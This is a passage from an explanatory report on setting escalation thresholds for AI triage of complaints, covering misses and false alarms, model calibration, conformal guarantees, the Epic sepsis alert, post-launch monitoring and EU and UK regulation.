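p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

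If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), so the office should escalate any complaint with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being serious. A 50% threshold makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

Of the 66 complaints about broken glasses, 6 were really about abuse, which is exactly the 1 in 11 threshold. Escalating them all causes 60 false alarms and avoids 6 misses, so the harms balance if one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. If a miss is worse than that, the office should read all 66.

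Some misses are worse than others. If the office weights a false alarm at 1, a missed immediate-danger complaint at 20 and any other missed serious complaint at 5, the probability thresholds for escalation are 1 in 21 for immediate danger and 1 in 6 for other serious complaints. The office needs a separate probability for each level to apply both thresholds.

### A lower threshold in the invented office

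Suppose that the office lowers its threshold and gets these results on the same month's complaints:

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated serious complaints caught | 152 of 160 | 158 of 160 |
| Indirect serious complaints caught | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Misses | 36 | 18 |
| False alarms | 294 | 980 |
| Precision | 36% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 90.0% |

Misses halve while accuracy falls by almost seven points, so a manager who watches accuracy would reject the change.

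Lowering the threshold finds 18 more serious complaints but adds 686 false alarms, or about 38 for each serious complaint. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the office should choose a threshold between the old and new ones, because complaints just below the old threshold are more often serious than those further down.

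Hours may be easier to think about than ratios. If each false alarm takes half an hour, the office spends 19 hours on false alarms for every extra serious complaint it finds. Many people would think that time well spent if it revealed that a nurse was hitting patients. Anyone who agrees but has written "ten to one" in the policy would need to raise that ratio.

Of the 18 remaining misses, 16 are indirect complaints. Lowering the threshold much further would take a very large amount of reading, because the 8,542 lowest-ranked complaints include about 533 ordinary ones for each serious one, which means more than 260 hours of reading per serious complaint. The office needs a system that ranks indirect complaints better, or some other way of finding them.

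### More escalations than staff can read

The office now escalates 458 complaints a month, which take 229 hours to read at half an hour each. Lowering the threshold would raise this to 1,162 complaints and 581 hours. If three caseworkers each have 120 hours a month for this work, they can read 720 complaints, so 442 would be left over.

If staff read the escalated complaints in order of arrival, they would reach about 113 of the 182 serious ones by the end of the month. At the old threshold, they would have read all 164 escalated serious complaints. The backlog also grows every month, and after half a year a new complaint would wait nearly four months to be read. The office would find serious complaints later than before because it would be escalating more complaints than its staff can read.

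Reading the highest-scoring complaints first is much better. The caseworkers would read the same 458 and then another 262, among which they should find at least six or seven more serious complaints. But they might never reach the lowest-scoring ones. The office's real threshold would then be the score at which they stop reading, regardless of its policy. To read every complaint flagged at the lower threshold, the office needs 221 more hours a month, or about two more caseworkers.

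### Ranking and threshold in the ChatGPT Health cases

Yamin and colleagues investigated whether ChatGPT Health missed emergencies because it ranked them poorly or because its threshold was too high. They could no longer test the same version of the tool, so they used GPT-5-mini, which reportedly underlies it, and five other models, each at three reasoning settings. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes-or-no decision. By comparing the answers, they could estimate the probability above which each model recommended emergency care, and therefore the cost ratio implied by its decisions.

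The models ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 at high reasoning effort. When the prompt gave no priorities, the models from other families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

The implied cost ratios varied a lot between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. An office that changes its model or reasoning setting may therefore change its threshold without meaning to.

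The researchers then specified in the prompt how serious a miss was relative to an unnecessary referral, from 100 times less serious to 100 times more. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instruction closely when reasoning was on. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but less than instructed. When the prompt described a miss as five or ten times as serious, GPT-5-mini with reasoning referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

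Stating a ratio takes little effort and is worth trying, but an office has to check the effect on its own cases. It also can't rely on the 1 in 11 formula, which assumes that 9% of the cases given a 9% probability are emergencies. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the cases were emergencies.

Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that experts have already reviewed. For each possible threshold, the office multiplies the number of misses by the cost ratio and adds the number of false alarms, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. This works if the ranking is good and the scores keep the same meaning over time. The office should measure recall on other cases, because the cases used to choose a threshold will make it look better than it is.

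A high threshold does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses. If a ranking catches 48% of emergencies at a false alarm rate of 10%, its AUC can be at most about 0.95 (0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 1), and it reaches that limit only if all the remaining emergencies are ranked next. GPT-5-mini's AUC was at least that high, so the tool should have been able to use its probabilities to catch more emergencies at the same false alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the tool may not have followed one consistent cost ratio. The question format may also have mattered, since the original test had four levels of care to choose from and this one had a yes or no answer. OpenAI has not published the tool's instructions.

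The high AUCs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the emergencies are versions of only four vignettes. On a larger set, which added textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies, the AUCs at high reasoning were 0.88 to 0.94. Physicians wrote all these cases, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model ranks a letter in which a relative mentions the harm in passing.

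### Dangers that a model represents but does not act on

Like ChatGPT Health, other systems can mention a danger without acting on it. In an example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient with heart disease reported occasional chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and advised emergency care if new or severe chest pain occurred. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the emergency advice was conditional and came after the anxiety explanation.

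In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge of hazards inside two small models. They used 400 patient messages, 144 of which contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B's flagged 51 (35%). They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers instead of its answer. On Qwen, the probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982.

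The researchers report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but that figure is exaggerated. They subtracted recall from AUC, and the two are not comparable. They also used a keyword search to decide whether an answer had flagged a hazard, and a better search raised Qwen's recall from 45% to 73%.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters, so a classifier that could only tell invented messages from real ones would have an AUC of 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 even on Qwen's earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal may come from individual words. Some gap probably remains, since Qwen missed 27% of hazards even with the better search.

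Basu and colleagues tried to correct the misses by changing the models' internal numbers as they wrote their answers. One method had no effect. Another, on Steerling, corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than random changes. The best method on Qwen corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections, which would raise recall from 45% to 56%.

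A more promising proposal is to use a probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person. However, an office would need access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give. It would also need many labelled serious complaints, including indirect ones, to train the probe.

### Other ways to catch a low-ranked complaint

An always-escalate rule sends a complaint to a person whatever its score. Rules based on words such as *overdose* mostly catch plainly stated complaints, though they would have caught the long morphine letter. A rule based on who is writing can catch complaints with no alarming words. If relatives and friends wrote 1,500 of the 9,542 unescalated complaints, reading those 1,500 would find the 24 misses among them.

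A second AI system can also read every complaint, with the office escalating whatever either system flags. If each system misses 18% of serious complaints, it is tempting to multiply and expect both to miss only 3%, or about six. But both systems are likely to struggle with indirect complaints. If each misses 5% of the plain ones and 70% of the indirect ones, both will miss

160 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.4 + 19.6 = 20

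This is still optimistic, because it assumes that within each kind of complaint the two systems' errors are unrelated.

| Remedy | Misses left | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra serious complaint found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 294 | – |
| Lower threshold | 18 | 980 | 38 |
| Second system, errors unrelated within each kind | 20 | 579 | 18 |
| Second system, identical errors | 36 | 294 | – |
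| Read everything written for someone else | 12 | 1,770 | 62 |

A second system could be the best value, but only if it fails on different complaints from the first. The overlap may be large, as it seemed to be for the urgent messages from parents in CARE-Bench. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) measures this overlap as the share of cases that every model rates too low. An office can calculate that share from its test set before paying for a second system. The office could also use a person as the second reader for a few types of complaint, as the rule about relatives does.

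### Why escalating when unsure is not enough

Many designs send a case to a person when the system is unsure. The system in *CRS-Triage* (2026), for example, defers any case whose confidence score is below a set level. With a yes-or-no label, this can be the same as lowering the probability of seriousness at which a case is escalated. A system that gives a complaint a 9% chance of being serious is 91% confident that it is not. Escalating every complaint on which confidence is below 95% therefore means escalating every complaint with more than a 5% chance of being serious.

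Sending low-confidence cases to human review fails when the system is confident and wrong. Zhu and colleagues gave 11 models simulated triage conversations based on hospital records. They counted an error as severe when a model put a patient from one of the two most urgent levels into one of the two least urgent. Most of the models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe errors, so this kind of review may work better with stronger models. But an office can't tell from a lower average how many dangerous errors would fall below its confidence threshold.

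Some systems use other warning signs. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) describes one that looks for possible HIV and also defers notes to a human when they are unlike its training data. This might catch a letter in an unfamiliar style, but it could miss a complaint about broken glasses, which looks ordinary. The benefit also depends on how heavily deferrals are penalized. On a score that weighs errors by their harm, the system got 0.96 when deferrals carried no penalty and 0.51 when each counted half as much as a missed diagnosis.

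### Methods that promise a limit on errors

Several recent methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold and then guarantee that some error rate will stay below a limit. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. The error rate it covers is often not the miss rate, so it is important to check which one it is.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, of which 71% were false. They set a budget for the share of *silenced* alarms that could be genuine. For each of up to 885 candidate rules, they counted the genuine alarms it would silence in a labelled sample and calculated an upper confidence limit on that share, corrected for trying many rules. They then chose the rule that silenced the most false alarms while keeping this limit within budget. When they instead picked the most permissive threshold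 whose observed share was within a 5% budget, the share on new alarms exceeded the budget in two-thirds of runs.

Over three repetitions with a 10% budget, the certified rules silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms in total, a miss rate of 16%. This kind of budget limits the elusion rate, which is the share of unescalated cases that are serious, so the invented office could meet a 5% budget by escalating nothing.

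Other methods guarantee that the system will be right about most cases overall. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined one based on conformal prediction, which lists every label that it cannot rule out. A person reviews the case unless the only label left is "not serious". If the list includes the right label for at least 90% of all cases, then for serious cases

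share with the right label on the list ≥ 1 − 0.10 / prevalence

The data covered 123 lung cancer patients, of whom 23% died within two years, so the guarantee for the patients who died was only 56%. At a prevalence of 2%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the guarantee offers no protection.

The guarantee's weakness showed in the data. After an adjustment for this group's lower death rate, one version had 91% overall coverage and sent only 42.5% of patients for human review, but it cleared 39% of those who later died. Setting a separate threshold for the patients who died reduced that 39% to 1.7%, but then 95.6% of all patients needed review.

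A true limit on the miss rate uses only the serious cases. The office lists the scores of *n* labelled serious complaints from lowest to highest. If new ones resemble them, the next serious complaint is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps around those scores, so

chance of scoring below the k-th lowest = k / (n + 1)

With 200 labelled serious complaints, a threshold at the tenth-lowest score gives a miss rate of at most 10/201, or just under 5%. The office needs at least 19 such complaints to guarantee a miss rate of no more than 5%, and at least 99 to guarantee no more than 1%.

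Meeting this guarantee can require escalating a large share of complaints. In the invented office, this threshold would leave nine misses. If the 16 lowest-ranked misses are spread evenly among the bottom 8,542 complaints, the office would have to escalate about 5,200 complaints, more than half of the total. The guarantee is valid, but it does not improve the ranking. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of passport-style photographs, found that conformal methods gave no better recall than an ordinary calibrated threshold at the same false alarm rate, partly because the comparison counted requests for a new photograph as misses.

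### Whether the limit holds within each group

An overall limit on misses can still allow a high miss rate in one group. All nine remaining misses could be indirect complaints, giving that group a miss rate of 23%. Syed and Yasaei found a similar problem in the 6% of alarms that had no usable pulse signal. Of the silenced alarms in that group, 7.5% were genuine, compared with 2.9% where all the signals were present, and the group exceeded the 5% budget in two of three repetitions. They note that never silencing alarms in this group, which amounts to an always-escalate rule, would add little burden.

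It is possible to set a separate error limit for each group, but the system may then decide far fewer cases itself. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that answered exam questions only when confident enough. With one threshold for everyone, errors exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. With a threshold for each difficulty level, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on one exam, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The method set no separate threshold for groups with fewer than 30 labelled cases, and it limited errors of all kinds rather than missed cases specifically.

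Separate thresholds are also least reliable for small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, calibrating on too few cases could shrink a rare subgroup's margin of error to a fifth of its usual width, so that it no longer covered the true values. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for every possible kind of case is impossible without further assumptions.

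The office also needs to know a complaint's group when it arrives to apply a separate threshold. It could therefore set a lower threshold for complaints written for someone else, but not for indirect ones, which it cannot identify at that point.

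## Approving the system and catching misses after launch

Once the office has chosen a threshold, somebody has to decide whether to let the system sort real complaints. The office should write down the conditions for approval before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to settle for whatever the system achieved.

### A minimum recall for each severity level and group

The office should set a minimum recall for each severity level and each named group, and compare that minimum with the lower end of the confidence interval for recall. A system that catches 9 of 10 serious complaints and one that catches 45 of 50 both have a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval starts at 60% for the first and 79% for the second. A rule based on measured recall would treat them alike, and a supplier could pass a small test by luck.

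Suppose that the office requires a lower end of at least 80% for immediate danger and 70% for everything else. At its current threshold, the system gets these results:

| Serious complaints | Escalated | Recall | Lower end | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63% | 80% | Fail |
| Other serious | 126 of 150 | 84% | 77% | 70% | Pass |
| Harm stated plainly | 152 of 160 | 95% | 90% | 70% | Pass |
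| Harm mentioned indirectly | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% | 70% | Fail |
| Written for someone else | 66 of 90 | 73% | 63% | 70% | Fail |
| Second-language writers | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% | 70% | Fail |
| All | 164 of 200 | 82% | 76% | 70% | Pass |

An office that required only an overall recall of at least 70% would approve this system. Using the lower threshold from the previous section would not make the system acceptable, because it would catch 24 of the 40 indirect complaints, and the lower end of the confidence interval for that recall is only 45%.

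If the software fails the test, the office could still use it to decide which complaints staff read first, as long as they read all of them soon enough. The office could also add a rule, such as having staff read every complaint written on someone else's behalf, and test the software and the rule together. The minimum should apply to the whole process, including what caseworkers do with the complaints they receive.

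### Groups too small to test

If a system catches all *n* serious complaints in a group, the lower end of Wilson's interval is n / (n + 3.84). A group therefore needs at least nine serious complaints to meet the 70% minimum, and at least 16 to meet the 80% minimum, even if the system catches them all.

If staff can recognise complaints from a smaller group on arrival, the office should record that group as "untested" and have a person read every complaint from it. Suppose prisoners send 100 complaints a month, two of them serious. Reading them all would take at most 50 hours a month, and every complaint would get a label. The office would have nine labelled serious complaints after about five months, or sooner if reviewers also label old letters from prisoners.

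This does not work for indirect complaints, because nobody can pick them out before reading them. If the office can't find enough of them to test, the safest choice is to have people keep reading everything.

### Comparison with the staff who do the work now

A system with a recall of 82% may still be better than the people it replaces. To find out, the office can run it for a month without showing its output to staff, who sort complaints as usual. Reviewers then label the complaints as they did for the test set, because scoring the staff against their own records would give them a recall of 100%.

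Suppose that this is the result for the invented month:

| Serious complaints | Number | Staff caught | System caught | Neither caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stated plainly | 160 | 146 | 152 | 1 |
| Harm mentioned indirectly | 40 | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| All | 200 | 170 | 164 | 12 |

The overall difference of six complaints could easily be due to chance, but the difference on indirect complaints probably isn't. Staff caught 17 indirect complaints that the system missed, and the system caught 5 that staff missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Replacing the staff with the system would leave the total number of misses nearly unchanged, but more of them would affect people who describe harm indirectly.

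The office also has to compare how many complaints staff and the system each escalate. If staff sent 700 complaints to the serious-cases desk and the system sent 458, some of the staff's advantage comes from escalating more. The fair comparison uses the system's 700 highest-ranked complaints.

Beating the staff shouldn't be enough for approval either, because staff in this example miss 40% of the indirect complaints. The office needs the fixed minimums as well. It should also be able to return to manual triage if the software fails. PHSO requires its staff to keep the skills to do their jobs without AI.

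### The Epic sepsis alert

A sepsis alert adopted by hundreds of hospitals shows the risk of relying on a supplier's figures. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released the alert in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an outside test of the alert. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the alert had a recall of 33%, a precision of 12% and an AUC of 0.63, making it less accurate than earlier reports had suggested. Results also varied greatly from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

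In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They suggest that the first version did badly partly because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alert based on the order may come too late to help.

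The second version was better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were fairly accurate. At a recall of 60%, precision was 13% to 26%, roughly double the first version's.

The threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could therefore have a recall far from 60% without knowing it. A complaints office that copies another office's threshold takes the same risk.

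The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the alert cannot reliably score patients that early without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Counting them all as misses would reduce recall from 60% to about 42% at the University of Michigan, though staff may have recognised many of them without an alert.

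Wong and colleagues also compared the alert with doctors by counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, which suggests that the alert often identifies patients before staff act. But the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so patients the doctors never treated did not count as cases. The study therefore couldn't measure how many cases the doctors missed altogether, or how often the alert would have caught them.

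The first version stayed in use after its failure was published. In August 2025, four years after the first outside test, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### A monthly sample of unescalated complaints

Recall can change after a system passes its pre-launch test, so the office should keep reading a random sample of the complaints that the system does not escalate. At 82% recall and 36 misses a month, a monthly sample of 500 contains about two misses on average. If misses double to 72 a month, recall falls to 64%, but the sample contains only about four.

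The office can add up several months and raise an alarm if the total is higher than chance would explain. The table uses the lowest alarm level that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time:

| Months | Complaints read | Misses found if nothing changed | Misses found if misses doubled | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5 | 32% |
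| 3 | 1,500 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 11 | 57% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 16 | 77% |

Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a change, so the office needs about five months. In that time the system would miss 180 more serious complaints than before. The office should also set its test dates in advance, since checking a running total every month would raise the chance of a false alarm well above 5%.

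Failures in a small group take much longer to detect. The system misses 8 of the 20 serious complaints from second-language writers. If it missed 16 instead, total misses would rise only from 36 to 44, and reliably detecting the change with the same monthly sample would take about six years. An office worried about a group has to take a separate, larger sample from it.

The sample is the least biased of the live checks, but it won't reveal misses that the reviewers also overlook. The reviewers should receive the sample mixed with escalated complaints, as with the test set.

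PHSO promises to retest its AI tools periodically while they are in use, log every input and output, and show accuracy, consistency and fairness on an internal dashboard. A committee will receive reports each quarter, and staff must get approval before making a material change to how a tool is used. However, PHSO's policy sets no minimum recall.

### Planted complaints

Staff can test the live system by planting invented complaints with known answers and checking whether it escalates them. This reveals a sudden failure much faster than a random sample does. Suppose the system normally misses 9 of 50 planted serious complaints. If its miss rate doubles, an alarm set at 15 misses has about an 85% chance of detecting the change in a single run. If the rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is less than 5%. The office could run the test every week and after each change by the supplier.

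Like the invented complaints in a test set, the test letters cover only what their writers thought of, so the system's 18% miss rate on them is weak evidence of how often it misses real letters. Staff also need to replace some of the test letters regularly, in case the supplier fixes the system only for those letters.

If planted complaints reach the serious-cases desk, they also test whether caseworkers act on them. The office must then be able to withdraw each one before anyone contacts a hospital about an invented patient.

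### Repeat complaints, appeals and injuries

The office learns of some missed complaints later, when the person writes again, appeals, goes to an ombudsman or suffers a recorded injury. It should trace each case back to the original complaint, check how the system ranked it, and look for similar complaints. One such case can reveal a serious fault that a monthly sample would probably miss.

But these later signs are a poor measure of how many complaints the system misses, partly because people who give up after one letter leave none. The signs can also misrepresent which kinds of complaints it misses. If 4 of the 8 plainly stated misses and 4 of the 28 indirect ones lead to a later sign within a year, the office learns of eight misses, half of them plainly stated. Plainly stated complaints were only 22% of all misses, so the office may spend too much of its time on them.

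People also rarely know that software sorted their complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, that it receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. That is weak evidence that the AI works well, because a customer whose complaint waited in the wrong queue would probably just complain about the delay.

Later signs can also mislead because the system influences them. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis and make the alert look more accurate. The same verification bias can affect complaint triage, because investigations find abuse mainly in complaints that were escalated.

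### More complaints, and more of them written with AI

The system can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the complaints change. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about European Union institutions. The number it handled rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490, and it attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help (European Ombudsman, 2026). Inquiries rose by only 19%. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* reports that people also used AI to help write their complaints.

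The change was larger at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor EDPS reports a sharp increase in complaints* gives a total of 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and links the rise to AI tools. Only 133 of the 2025 complaints were admissible, meaning the office could deal with them. Although that was 23% more than in 2024, the admissible share fell from about 19% to 5%. Admissible complaints aren't the same as serious ones, but the share of serious complaints could fall in a similar way if AI makes minor ones easier to send.

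Suppose the invented office's ordinary complaints double to 19,600 while serious ones stay at 200. If the system's error rates don't change, it still misses 36 serious complaints, but it raises 588 false alarms instead of 294, and precision falls from 36% to 22%. Reading the escalated complaints would take 376 hours a month, slightly more than the three caseworkers have.

The share of unescalated complaints that are serious would halve, from 0.38% to 0.19%, so the office might think the system had improved. If misses also doubled, to 72, the share would be 0.38% again and the increase in misses would be hidden. This is another reason to convert the share into a number of misses.

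AI also changes the wording. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimates from a small early sample that AI probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. These replies come from people already in a dispute, so the estimate doesn't cover new complaints. AI made some replies clearer, but others were very long or cited rules that don't exist. Professional representatives have sent about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

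Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* lists common signs of AI writing, including legal language, a rigid structure, repeated phrases and references to laws that have little to do with the case. It advises agencies to ask people whose complaints are unclear to explain them in their own words.

None of these organisations tested how such letters affect triage software, so the likely effects below are inferred. If chatbots add legal language to complaints about parking, a classifier trained on older letters may raise more false alarms. If chatbots remove anger from complaints about assault, the classifier may miss more of them. Long letters could also obscure the harm, as in the office's test with the morphine overdose.

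An AI tool may also leave out the fact that matters. It could turn the complaint about Dad's glasses into *I wish to complain formally about repeated damage to my father's property and the failure of staff to provide an adequate explanation*. This version omits the night nurse, and no triage system or caseworker could recover that detail from it. A good chatbot might ask what happened and help the writer state the suspicion plainly. The Financial Ombudsman Service notes that AI can help people who face language barriers or find writing difficult, so recall for second-language writers could improve.

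The office can test this by having several chatbots rewrite complaints that reviewers have already labelled. Someone should first check which rewritten complaints still contain the serious fact. If the triage system misses a fact that is still there, the system needs improvement. If the chatbot left the fact out, the office could change its complaint form to ask directly whether anyone is hurt, afraid or in danger.

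### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include some emergency triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, give as examples software that ranks patients in an emergency department and software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue, even if a person decides which call to answer first. They exclude software that only transcribes emergency calls.

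These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting emergency calls. The start date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them, which can include medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

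Suppliers of high-risk systems will need a plan for monitoring them after launch, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Suppliers must also look for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination. Testing for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that an office would not normally be allowed to process. The 2026 regulation permits processing such data where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI.

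Ordinary complaint sorting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also says that software for handling complaints about loan or insurance decisions is outside the credit-scoring category if it doesn't assess creditworthiness itself.

The rules are less clear for some ombudsmen. Under the draft guidelines, AI that helps an ombudsman interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for either party, so AI used by an ombudsman that only makes recommendations is outside this category. The draft exempts court software that sorts claims by type, but not software that recommends whether to admit a claim. A system that judges the seriousness of complaints falls between those examples, and the draft does not settle how to treat it.

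In the UK, the FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* already requires financial firms to monitor regularly what customers experience, including from customer support. Firms must be able to tell whether one group of a product's customers gets different outcomes from another and whether the firm has harmed anyone, and they must act if a group does worse. The rule doesn't mention AI or complaint triage, but it probably applies where poor sorting leaves some customers without the support they need. It sets no minimum recall and doesn't cover hospitals or public ombudsmen.

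Many firms may not be meeting this duty. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026), the FCA's July review found limited evidence that firms check whether outcomes differ between groups, and some firms had not defined a poor outcome. The Financial Ombudsman Service warns that rigid or opaque triage software could filter out people with unusual vulnerabilities. It wants the FCA to issue guidance asking firms to show that their automated triage identifies and supports vulnerable customers.
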